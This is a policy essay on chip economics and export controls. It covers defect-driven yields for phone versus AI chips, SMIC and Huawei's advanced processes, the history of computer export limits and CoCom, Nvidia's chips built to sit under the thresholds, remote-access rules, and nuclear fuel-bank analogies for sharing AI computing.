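At 0.5 defects per square centimeter, a wafer still yields about 360 working phone chips but only about one working AI chip. If a wafer costs $30,000, the wafer cost of a working phone chip rises from $55 to $83 as defects increase from 0.1 to 0.5 per square centimeter. A phone maker can absorb an extra $28 on a phone that sells for $900. The wafer cost of a working AI chip rises from about $1,075 to nearly $28,000, excluding memory and packaging.

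At a defect density of 0.1, a fab gives up about 20 phone chips for each AI chip it makes, and an AI chip is worth far more than that. At 0.5, it gives up about 334. A company that wants to make money will therefore start with phone chips and move to AI chips as defects decline. Each phone wafer also helps engineers find the causes of defects, so phone sales fund the learning that later makes AI chips affordable.

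TSMC followed this order at 3 nm. Apple put a 3 nm processor in a phone in September 2023, and AMD's 3 nm accelerator arrived in 2025. Clarke's *TSMC opens up 2nm wafer fab, races to mass production* relayed reports of 2 nm yields of 60 to 70 percent before volume production began. If those figures were for a phone-sized chip, the process had about 0.4 defects per square centimetre and would have produced only about two good 814 square mm chips per wafer.

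The calculation is simplified, and several of its assumptions make large chips look worse than they are. It ignores the narrow gaps where the saw cuts and gives both chips the same defect rate. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more chips untouched. The formula Y = (1 + AD/α)^−α allows for this, where a smaller α means more clustering. With α at 3, a wafer with 0.5 defects per square centimetre gives nearly five good AI chips instead of one.

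Designers also build in spares. The H100 has 144 computing blocks, and Nvidia sells it with at most 132 switched on, so a defect in one block need not ruin the chip. A design that could tolerate up to two defects anywhere on the chip would yield 14 working AI chips per wafer at 0.5 defects per square centimeter. Defects in some parts of a real chip would still ruin it, so the actual gain would be smaller.

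Splitting the chip helps even more. If a designer divides the 814 square mm chip into four equal pieces, tests them separately and joins only the good ones, a wafer at 0.5 defects per square centimeter yields about 108 good pieces. That is enough for 27 complete sets, almost as many chips as the undivided design gives at 0.1 defects. Splitting moves much of the difficulty from the fab to the packaging plant, where some assemblies will fail, and the pieces need extra area for their connections. Even so, a poor process delays AI chips less than the simple formula implies.

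A government may not care about profit. At 0.5 defects per square centimeter, 100 million phone chips would need about 278,000 wafers. The same number of wafers could instead yield about 300,000 working AI chips. A commercial buyer would refuse to pay for AI chips at that yield, but a state with no other way to get them might pay.

### SMIC and Huawei since the Mate 60

Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020 and had to find a manufacturer in China. Its Mate 60 Pro went on sale in August 2023 with the Kirin 9000S processor. TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study how they were made, traced the processor to SMIC's 7 nm-class process. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it needed extra exposures on older lithography machines, and each extra exposure added cost and another chance of a flaw.

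SMIC's 7 nm products appeared in an order that fits the argument about small chips. The first that TechInsights found, in 2022, was a tiny Bitcoin-mining chip. A phone processor of about 107 square mm came next. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that Huawei had raised the yield of its latest AI chips to nearly 40 percent, from about 20 percent a year earlier, and that making them had become profitable for the first time.

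The yield formula can be used to estimate phone chip yields roughly. If the AI chip was six times as large as the phone chip, a 20 percent yield on the AI chip implies about 76 percent on the phone chip, and a 40 percent yield implies 86 percent. SMIC may have counted AI chips with some faulty blocks switched off as good, in which case the real phone chip yields were lower. Even so, phone chips were probably a reasonable business while the AI chips were still losing money.

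Making phone chips may have helped SMIC reduce defects, but Huawei did not wait for good yields before making AI accelerators. It was already ordering AI chips from SMIC in 2023, because Chinese customers who could not buy Nvidia's best products would pay for something worse. Many of Huawei's accelerators from that period also contained silicon that TSMC had made for another customer.

SMIC's newest known process, N+3, has again appeared in a phone. A teardown described by Lee (2026) in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* found that the Kirin 9030 is made with it. N+3 packs transistors more densely than its predecessor, but Lee still classes it as 7 nm and reports that the chip is much less power-efficient than its foreign rivals. TSMC was already selling 2 nm wafers by then.

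Huawei has responded by changing the design of its chips. It launched the Mate 90 series on 1 October 2026 at 5,999 to 9,499 yuan, or very roughly $870 to $1,380. The standard model has the Kirin 9030, while the most expensive has the Kirin 9050 Pro, which uses a technique Huawei calls logic folding (Chu, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, 2026). The technique is meant to shorten the distance signals travel instead of shrinking the transistors. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* reports that the Kirin 9050 Pro consists of stacked layers. Before the launch, Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, acknowledged that the company still faced constraints (AsiaOne, *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design*, 2026).

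In September, Huawei also brought forward the release of its next AI accelerator, the Ascend 960. The training version is now due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, according to the Russian technology publisher Open Systems (2026). A second version, for processing users' prompts and making recommendations, should follow in the third quarter. Huawei says each will be about twice as powerful as its predecessor. But the company admitted that it could not make enough accelerators to meet demand (Peddie, 2026).

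When yields on large chips were poor, phone orders gave SMIC a use for its advanced wafers. Now that AI chips are worth making, the shortage means that every wafer used for Kirin phone processors is one Huawei cannot use for Ascend AI chips.

### Phone buyers, state money and state orders

SMIC's accounts make it hard to believe that phone chips alone paid for any of this. Smartphone chips of all kinds brought in 14.3 percent of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21.5 percent a year earlier. That is at most about $456 million, less than half the $946 million of depreciation in the quarter's cost of sales. In dollars, phone revenue fell 10.3 percent over the year while total revenue rose 33.9 percent, according to CFi (2026), a Chinese financial news site.

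SMIC doesn't publish its revenue by process, so outsiders can't tell how much Huawei's processors contribute, but most of its business is clearly in older chips. By Ifeng's calculation, SMIC earns about $1,008 per 200 mm-equivalent wafer. That is about $2,270 for a 300 mm wafer, which has 2.25 times the area, while a 2 nm wafer at TSMC reportedly sells for $30,000. Pan reported in *China's top foundry SMIC posts record revenue despite US sanction warning* that demand for older chips pushed SMIC's quarterly revenue past $2 billion for the first time in 2024. Chips for televisions, household appliances and other consumer goods have done more than phone processors to keep the company as a whole in business.

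State money mattered most at the start. In May 2020, more than three years before the Mate 60, two state-backed funds agreed to invest $2.25 billion in SMIC South, SMIC's Shanghai subsidiary for its most advanced processes. The investment reduced SMIC's stake to 38.5 percent. Phone buyers could not have financed the 7 nm line then because it did not yet work. A fund that will wait years for a return, or accept a poor one, provides a subsidy even if the accounts show no grant.

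SMIC as a whole is profitable. Wen (2026), writing in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily, reports a profit of 7.3 billion yuan for the first nine months of 2026, or 5.6 billion without one-off items. SMIC would therefore have made money without those items. They can include investment gains as well as government grants, so the difference between the two figures does not measure the subsidy. The published accounts do not show whether SMIC's advanced lines would be profitable on their own.

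Beijing also influences who buys the chips and who gets the wafers. TrendForce relayed a Wall Street Journal report from late 2025 that the government had ordered state-backed data centres to use only Chinese AI chips. The order worsened a shortage, and officials began to ration SMIC's output and direct it to Huawei. Huawei makes both phones and accelerators, so it's unclear from the report which product got the wafers. But such an order gives AI chips guaranteed customers, who will put up with high prices and modest performance. By June 2026, analysts expected Huawei and another Chinese designer, Cambricon, to dominate the country's market for AI server chips (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*).

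The state funded SMIC's advanced line, phone orders gave it volume while the yield was low, and state orders now help sustain demand for AI wafers. American export controls also helped SMIC by removing much of its foreign competition. Without Huawei's phones, SMIC would probably still have made AI chips, but later or at greater cost to the government. The phones also gave the process an ordinary purpose, so an official could truthfully have said in 2023 that SMIC's 7 nm line served phone buyers, even though SMIC was learning to make accelerators from the same production.

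AI demand is now reaching SMIC's older fabs. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that co-chief executive Zhao Haijun attributed the strong third quarter of 2026 to faster than expected demand for AI-related chips. He named power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which support an AI server without doing its main calculations and can be made with older processes. An older fab may therefore now serve AI demand as well as cars and appliances, although it still cannot make a competitive accelerator.

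### What memory and packaging still limit

The 5.1 million AI chips in the wafer calculation would also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Wei told analysts in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight it was limiting customers' growth, and that he would welcome help from competitors. TSMC is spending 10 to 20 percent of its 2026 budget on packaging, testing, mask making and related work.

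China's shortage is worse because Washington has restricted the sale of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024. CNews (2026), a Russian technology site, reported in September that Chinese designers had raised the prices of new AI chips by up to 50 percent as memory from the world's main producers became more expensive. More wafers from SMIC would not solve the memory shortage.

Phone production may help with packaging, though not with memory. Huawei's stacked phone processor gives its suppliers a reason to join layers of silicon at high volume, and some of that experience could carry over to accelerators. But an accelerator package is far larger and must also hold several memory stacks, so suppliers that succeed with phones may still fail with accelerators.

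AI demand also hurts the phone market through memory. Memory makers have shifted production towards AI, making ordinary memory scarcer and phones more expensive to build. By late 2025 SMIC's phone customers had become cautious about ordering processors because they were unsure of getting memory to go with them, according to TrendForce's *Memory Shortage Reportedly Triggers Order Caution from Smartphone Clients, Pressuring SMIC* (2025). A year later Fu and Wang (2026), analysts at the Chinese broker Everbright Securities, found that SMIC was moving capacity no longer used for phones and some other consumer products to specialty memory and power chips, much of it for AI equipment.

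## How does consumer demand weaken chip export controls?

Governments find it hard to restrict a chip that millions of people want in a computer or games console. In the 1990s, ordinary computers repeatedly exceeded American limits meant for supercomputers, and officials kept raising the limits. Gaming cards pose a similar problem for the current limits on AI chips. Companies that sell chips and chipmaking machines also have large Chinese revenues to protect. However, most of the pressure on today's controls comes from AI companies rather than consumers, and a few restrictions have held for years.

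### Computers that outgrew the limit

American officials used to rate computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) reports that any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence in 1992. By 2004 most new desktop computers ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS.

From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies could buy almost anything, while Iran, North Korea and a few others could buy almost nothing. China, Russia and India were in Tier 3, where the limit kept changing.

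| Date | Fastest computer a civilian buyer in Tier 3 could import without an individual licence |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS |
| August 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 MTOPS |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |

The limit rose 27-fold in about six years, even though faster computers still had military uses. In May 1999 a House of Representatives Select Committee judged that China was using high-performance computers for nuclear weapons work, and that machines of 2,000 MTOPS or more could help with it. Five weeks later the White House's *Export Controls on Computers* (1999) announced higher limits. The security agencies had found no definite level at which computing power became useful to a military, and the administration raised the limits because it considered machines of up to 6,500 MTOPS too widely available to control. The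 Commerce Department also raised its limit for single processors from 1,200 to 1,900 MTOPS. Intel's Pentium III, then a standard desktop chip, exceeded the old limit at about 1,300 MTOPS.

Apple launched the Power Mac G4 during these changes, on 31 August 1999. The 450 MHz model ran at 2,775 MTOPS, according to TechJunkie's *Was Apple’s 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?*. Steve Jobs announced that the government classed it as a supercomputer and prohibited Apple from exporting it to more than 50 countries. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* describes an advertisement in which tanks surround the computer.

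The real restriction was much milder. A civilian buyer in China could import a computer of that speed without an individual licence, but the exporter had to notify the US government, which had ten days to require one. Military buyers did need a licence. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) ended both requirements for computers of that speed on 23 January 2000, so Apple's new computer was above the limit for less than five months.

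Japan briefly applied weapons-related controls to a games console. Sony launched the PlayStation 2 on 4 March 2000 and shipped 1.4 million in a month. The trade ministry worried that a missile guidance system could use the console's image processing. Exporters needed a licence for more than $472 worth of such goods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sony’s High-Tech Playstation2 Will Require Military Export License*. The console cost $376, so anyone taking two abroad without permission risked up to five years in prison. Sony hoped to sell millions in Europe and the United States, and Widescreen Review reported that the company would not compromise its technology to escape the controls. By 18 April the ministry was simplifying the procedure, according to Hong (2000). The trade minister called the console "a general-purpose product". Sony had described the controls as little more than extra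 paperwork, so they probably never threatened its sales.

Mass-market machines also weakened the limits because buyers could link them together. In *Export Controls* (2000), the GAO, Congress's audit office, called the American system ineffective for this reason. The House committee had quoted a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory estimate that linking the machines added only about 10 percent to the cost of the hardware.

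Manufacturers could also exaggerate how common fast computers would become. Officials chose the 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS with a forthcoming server in mind that had 32 Intel Itanium processors. IT World Canada reported that GAO later found that only one of ten companies it surveyed had such a system, and that the government had relied too heavily on industry evidence. The spread of ordinary computers justified the 1999 increases, but it hardly justified a limit at least 15 times the speed of a 2004 desktop.

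### Gaming cards and chips built to the limit

The American controls of October 2022 restricted a chip only if it met both of two thresholds. Its score on a measure now called total processing performance (TPP) had to reach 4,800, and its links to other chips had to carry at least 600 gigabytes a second. TPP is the number of operations the chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is handling.

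The second test spared gaming cards, which don't need fast links. The rule restricted Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,992, but not its faster RTX 4090 gaming card. The RTX 4090 could do 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gave it a TPP of 5,285.

Nvidia then made the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second, and later the H800, which was limited in the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs the controls, found that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (quoted in Allen and Goldston, 2025, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*). Allen told Congress that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, using 2.8 million chip-hours.

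In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The controls now cover any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. They also cover data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. If it is 4,800 or more, anyone exporting these chips to China must notify BIS in advance or get a licence.

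| Nvidia chip | Market | TPP | What kept it outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | Data centres | 4,992 | Slowed links, until October 2023 |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | Gaming | 5,285 | Slow links, until October 2023 |
| RTX 4090 D (2023) | Gaming | 4,707 | TPP below 4,800 |
| H20 (2024) | Data centres | 2,368 | TPP below 2,400 and density of 2.9 |
| RTX 5090 D (2025) | Gaming | About 4,750 | TPP below 4,800 |

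Nvidia made the RTX 4090 D by switching off 11 percent of the card's cores, which brought it 2 percent under the export limit. For the RTX 5090 D, Nvidia kept all the graphics cores and cut only the AI performance, by 29 percent. This was a fair use of the exemption because gamers lost very little.

The H20 was a data-center chip, not a gaming chip. Its total processing performance (TPP) was low, but it had more memory and higher memory bandwidth than the H100, which helps when running trained AI models. The Institute for Progress's *The H20 Problem* counted more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, awaiting export to Chinese companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

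Washington has since begun to allow sales of chips far above its limits, and consumers did not bring about this change either. Since 15 January 2026, BIS has reviewed licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, nearly ten times the lowest limit. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists some of the conditions, including sufficient supply in the United States, testing there, and checks on customers and remote users.

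The gaming exemption depends partly on how a company markets its chip, which is easy to manipulate. BIS has therefore put the burden of proof on chip factories. Under a January 2025 rule, a factory must presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip. The presumption could be rebutted, for example, by showing that the packaged chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors, as phone processors did. The rule scheduled higher limits for 2027 and 2029 for chips without high-bandwidth memory, so BIS had planned for consumer chips to gain transistors. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

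Ordinary computer processors could cause the next problem of this kind. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out that the rule also applies to them if they exceed the performance limits.

### What suppliers earn in China

In their 2024 financial years, the American chipmaking equipment companies Applied Materials and Lam Research earned revenue in China equal to 37 percent and 42 percent of their totals, respectively. ASML earned 36 percent of its revenue there in 2024, or about €10 billion. Nvidia was less dependent on China, earning 13 percent of its revenue there, or $17 billion, in the year to January 2025.

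Suppliers argue that lost sales leave them less money for research and so reduce the American lead. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* accepts that this could happen. The argument is stronger for the toolmakers than for Nvidia, because AI companies elsewhere have been ordering more accelerators than TSMC can package.

The toolmakers' customers also have a stronger civilian case, since many make older chips for cars and appliances. But the same machines can often make more advanced chips. Immersion lithography machines, the most advanced kind short of EUV, can easily print 28 nm chips, and SMIC has used them to print 7 nm chips. Washington's 2022 rules therefore restricted equipment partly by the factory it was going to. They covered factories making logic chips at 16 nm or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nm or below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. Exporters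 applying such rules have to rely heavily on what buyers say about their plans.

Suppliers' governments also acted at different times. The United States announced its controls in October 2022, but the Dutch licensing rule for advanced immersion machines took effect only in September 2023. Lind and Mastanduno write in *Hard Then, Harder Now* that Chinese firms stockpiled machines in the meantime. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023 and 41 percent in 2024.

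Washington made exceptions for its allies' companies too. It gave Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC standing waivers to keep equipping their factories in China below the most advanced level, then replaced the waivers with annual approvals for 2026. SK Hynix's chairman had said of giving up the Chinese market, "We won't be able to recover."

Lobbying helped loosen U.S. export limits on computers in 1999. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers* describes months of pressure from manufacturers, who persuaded Republican leaders in Congress to write to President Clinton. Even Christopher Cox, whose committee had just warned about Chinese military use, said the industry needed help.

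The next year a coalition that included Apple, Dell, IBM and Intel asked the Senate to shorten the six-month wait before new limits took effect. Hoydysh (2000) told senators in *Prepared Testimony of Dan Hoydysh* that Apple had been unable to sell the G4 in over 50 countries, which overstated the restriction, as Jobs had. The House had already voted 415 to 8 for a 60-day wait.

The influence of lobbying on AI chip controls is harder to isolate. In April 2025 the United States began to require licences for the H20, and by August it had agreed to let sales resume. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had made the case to President Trump in person. But Lind and Mastanduno cite reports that Beijing eased its controls on critical minerals in return.

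### CoCom and its members' trade

The Cold War offers a longer record of how commerce affects export controls. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which agreed on technology that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. According to Lind and Mastanduno, CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its list was short and limited to militarily important goods. In the 1970s, as relations with Moscow improved, members requested thousands of exceptions a year. The United States made its own exceptions too, and the Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviets precision machines for making ball bearings. Those machines probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

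In the 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg violated export controls by selling the Soviets advanced milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had turned down earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered when it learned that French firms were selling similar equipment. Reactor sellers have likewise justified concessions on enrichment by arguing that a competitor would otherwise make the sale.

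CoCom's troubles came partly from commerce and partly from European governments' belief that trade would improve relations with Moscow. When Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline in the early 1980s, their governments told them to ignore the embargo and fulfil their contracts. But allies were sometimes stricter than the United States. When the United States raised its supercomputer limit for countries outside the Soviet bloc to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993, Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500.

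Nobody knows how much CoCom slowed the Soviet Union. Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. The department later calculated that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. These figures are hard to reconcile, and neither separates the effect of the controls from the weaknesses of Soviet industry. Lind and Mastanduno give more weight to those weaknesses. The Soviets obtained much Western equipment, but their factories struggled to copy or improve it.

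CoCom's history suggests that commercial interests weaken export controls most when the list of controlled goods is long and members disagree about the danger. Both problems are worse for chip controls. CoCom's members did at most 10 percent of their trade with the Soviet bloc, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Chinese companies are also much better than Soviet ones at using what they obtain.

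### Customers for Chinese toolmakers

A chipmaker that can buy from any supplier has little reason to try an unproven machine, because one bad step can ruin whole batches of wafers. This made it hard for Chinese toolmakers to get the factory experience they needed to improve. Export controls gave Chinese chipmakers a reason to take the risk. Between 2021 and 2024, annual revenue rose from 9.7 billion yuan to 29.8 billion at Naura, China's largest toolmaker, and from 3.1 billion to 9.1 billion at AMEC, which specialises in etching machines.

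Beijing has also guaranteed customers for Chinese toolmakers. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers. China's drive for self-sufficiency also predates the American controls. The controls probably sped up the switch to Chinese tools, but the toolmakers' growth alone does not show by how much.

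In *H200*, Lewis puts more of the blame on Washington. He was the Commerce Department's public contact for the 1999 computer rule. He argues that the old limits became obsolete, failed to keep China two generations behind, and encouraged it to invest in its own chips. He gives similar examples from satellites and drones. Lind and Mastanduno report that American satellite makers' share of the world market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, as foreign companies designed satellites without American parts. Lewis picks mostly failures, so his examples show that controls can backfire but not how often they do.

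Consumer demand can support a restricted company such as YMTC, which makes flash memory for storage in phones and computers. Apple considered buying YMTC's memory for iPhones in 2022 but dropped the idea under political pressure in Washington. BIS later put YMTC on its Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence. YMTC has kept expanding despite losing Apple as a potential customer.

CXMT makes working memory for phones and computers. It forecast revenue of 55 billion to 58 billion yuan for 2025, up from 24 billion in 2024. Much of the growth came from a memory shortage that pushed up prices. CXMT is also trying to develop high-bandwidth memory, which Washington wants to keep from China, and its sales of phone and computer memory help pay for that work.

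Chinese toolmakers are weakest in lithography. Huawei is building a large research centre for it and has recruited former employees of ASML, Applied Materials and Lam. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype lithography machine that could produce extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

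### AI buyers, smugglers and rented chips

Licensing rules can do little to keep a consumer chip from blacklisted buyers when anyone can order it online. China's Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, is on an American blacklist. It still acquired Nvidia's GeForce RTX gaming chips, versions of which were on sale on the shopping site Taobao, according to a Wall Street Journal review that Lind and Mastanduno cite.

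The smuggling of data-centre chips does not depend on consumer demand. Lind and Mastanduno cite journalists who traced $1 billion of Nvidia chips smuggled into China during Trump's second term. Households have no use for these data-centre chips, so a stricter rule on gaming cards would not stop the smuggling.

Chinese AI companies have also used restricted chips without importing them, by renting time in foreign data centres, which was legal for years, or by buying chips through subsidiaries abroad. In May 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance that companies headquartered in China needed licences for advanced chips wherever they operated. Quartz (2026) reported that it was unclear whether such companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia.

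A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 directly targets renting computing power. BIS (2026) wants to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get round the limits on shipments. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200 chips. The rule can count linked data centres as one. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

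The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts many buyers headquartered in the United States. It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

The November rule exempts commercial recommenders, the systems that choose which videos or products to show people, so the rules for data centres now contain a civilian exemption too. BIS may find this exemption harder to police than the one for gaming cards, because the chips that run a recommender can also train other AI models.

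### Controls that have held

The Netherlands has blocked ASML from shipping EUV machines to China since 2019, and the restriction has held. ASML is the only seller of these expensive machines, and buyers need its help to keep them running. Chinese phone buyers would benefit from chips made with EUV, but they cannot buy the machines themselves, and the sale of a machine cannot be hidden among millions of others. Processors are much harder to control because so many dealers sell them. Intel alone had more than 50,000 authorised dealers in 2000.

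According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the equipment controls have held SMIC at the 7 nm class. The paper projected that the best American AI chips would be seventeen times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027, and calculated that Huawei could not close the gap even by making four million chips that year. Huawei has since brought forward its next accelerator, so the seventeenfold estimate may be too high.

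Consumer demand does not explain why Washington was slower to restrict high-bandwidth memory than processors. The memory has few makers and almost no consumer buyers, so it should have been easier to control. But Washington chose to concentrate its first rules on logic chips, and Chinese firms were able to buy huge quantities of the memory before it was restricted in December 2024.

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, questions whether the total number of chips in China is the right measure. It argues that China mainly needs enough chips for one company to match the largest American training runs, and that it already has enough to match a run on about 100,000 chips. If so, the equipment controls could hold back Chinese chipmaking for years and still leave one favoured laboratory well supplied with chips.

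## Can a state's civilian need be met without giving it the sensitive plant?

A country that is refused centrifuges or lithography machines still needs reactor fuel or chips. Suppliers can try to meet that need by guaranteeing the product, owning and running the plant themselves, or letting the country have the plant and sending inspectors. A fuel guarantee suits a country that has a few reactors and only wants electricity. All three options work less well for chips, mainly because a chip keeps computing for years after delivery and governments have never agreed on which computing to forbid.

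### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

In October 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed that only plants under multinational control should enrich uranium or separate plutonium. The rule would have covered countries that already had such plants, and everyone else would have received assured supplies. According to the International Peace Institute, many governments were unwilling to hand over their plants, so the talks narrowed to guaranteeing fuel. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, offered money for a fuel reserve that the IAEA would own, and the agency's board approved the reserve in December 2010.

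The bank opened in October 2019 at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. It holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, as uranium hexafluoride in 60 steel cylinders. The IAEA says this is enough for one full core of a 1-gigawatt reactor, or three reloads. It is roughly 1 percent of what the world's reactors use in a year. Donors gave $150 million, enough to set up the bank and run it for an estimated 20 years, according to The Times of Central Asia.

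A country can apply to buy from the IAEA's uranium bank if exceptional circumstances have cut off fuel to a power station and the country cannot buy elsewhere. It must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force and no safeguards problem that the IAEA's board is considering. The director general decides on the application. The buyer pays the market price, and the agency uses the money to restock the bank, as Power Technology explains. The bank doesn't store fuel assemblies, so the buyer must then find a company to turn the uranium into assemblies that fit its reactor.

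*IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*, in The Astana Times, reports, citing the host plant, that nobody had yet requested any of the uranium. The bank has not visibly changed any government's mind about enrichment, which Saudi Arabia and South Korea have both pursued since it opened, though an unused reserve can still be worth having.

The eligibility rule also excludes Iran, whose safeguards record the board has been reviewing for much of the time since 2003. The precaution is sensible, but it means the bank cannot serve the country that complains most about unreliable suppliers.

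### Why governments kept their enrichment rights

Customers of the IAEA bank do not have to give up anything, and the IAEA says the bank does not affect a member's right to develop its own fuel-cycle plants. The United States planned a reserve with stricter terms. It intended to dilute surplus highly enriched uranium and sell the product only to countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing.

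Even an offer without that condition met resistance. In November 2009 the IAEA's board voted on a Russian plan to keep 120 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia for countries whose supply had failed. Eight members voted against it and three abstained. The International Peace Institute explains that critics feared fuel guarantees could be a first step towards eroding Article IV. They also noticed that most of the eleven proposals then under discussion came from countries that sold fuel. Their suspicion was reasonable, since the United States was then asking the Nuclear Suppliers Group to stop enrichment technology from reaching any new country.

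The bargain was also a poor one for most buyers. A government loses nothing by keeping its right to enrich, even if it has no plans to use it. In return for giving up that right, it would get insurance against a supply cut-off that it probably thought unlikely. Fuel stored in Kazakhstan would not help a government that wanted a plant to train engineers or gain bargaining power. Japan's reactor fleet was too large to rely on three reloads of fuel.

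The United Arab Emirates, a donor to the fuel bank, renounced enrichment in 2009 to get American nuclear cooperation. The bank held no uranium until ten years later, so it had little influence on the decision.

### Offers of chips and computing time

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed a similar bargain for AI. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Under O'Keefe's plan, the United States and its allies would regulate their most advanced AI systems, share the benefits with other members, and keep the necessary chips from countries that did not join. A member could choose among benefits such as subsidised use of AI models, reserved computing capacity, help training its own specialists, or cash. A member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and software.

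O'Keefe sees a risk that a country might take the chips and models and then leave. Fuel suppliers face less of this risk because a reactor burns its fuel and needs more within a year or two, while an accelerator works for years without its maker's help. Renting out computing time from a data centre abroad would protect the chip supplier, but it would leave the customer exposed, because the supplier could cut off access within minutes.

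A neutral stockpile of accelerators modelled on the Kazakh bank would not solve this, because accelerators become outdated within a few years, while uranium in a sealed cylinder is still useful decades later. Sharing AI models may be easier in one respect, since copying software does not use it up, as a LawAI commentary notes, but running a model for millions of people still takes chips. If the supplier fears what people might do with the model, sharing it would also hand over the thing the supplier wants to restrict.

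The current American programmes are closer to export promotion than to a guarantee of supply. The government is setting up a national centre as the main gateway for selling American AI abroad, according to the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reported that the exports programme had drawn 78 applications by July, three times what officials expected. In November the Commerce Department picked 33 groups of companies for priority export review, according to Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Faster review helps sellers without guaranteeing buyers anything. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme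 to approve deals that companies would have made anyway.

Qatar has a firmer arrangement. The U.S. Department of Commerce will authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Qatar's national AI company can have up to 100,000 of them, and the other 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. The deal sets security rules for physical and remote access and requires checks on customers. Qatar gets a large amount of computing power without a fab, though American companies will run most of it.

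Any such promise depends on the government that makes it. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule two days before it was due to take effect (National Institute for Public Policy, 2026). That change suited many buyers, but the next one might not. In June 2026 Washington let companies use Anthropic's Mythos model again after blocking it (Zimmermann, 2026). An article on the law and policy site Just Security argues that India is already hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because Washington has moved away from rules-based export controls. Buyers may also be able to turn to China. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation whose plans include sharing technology.

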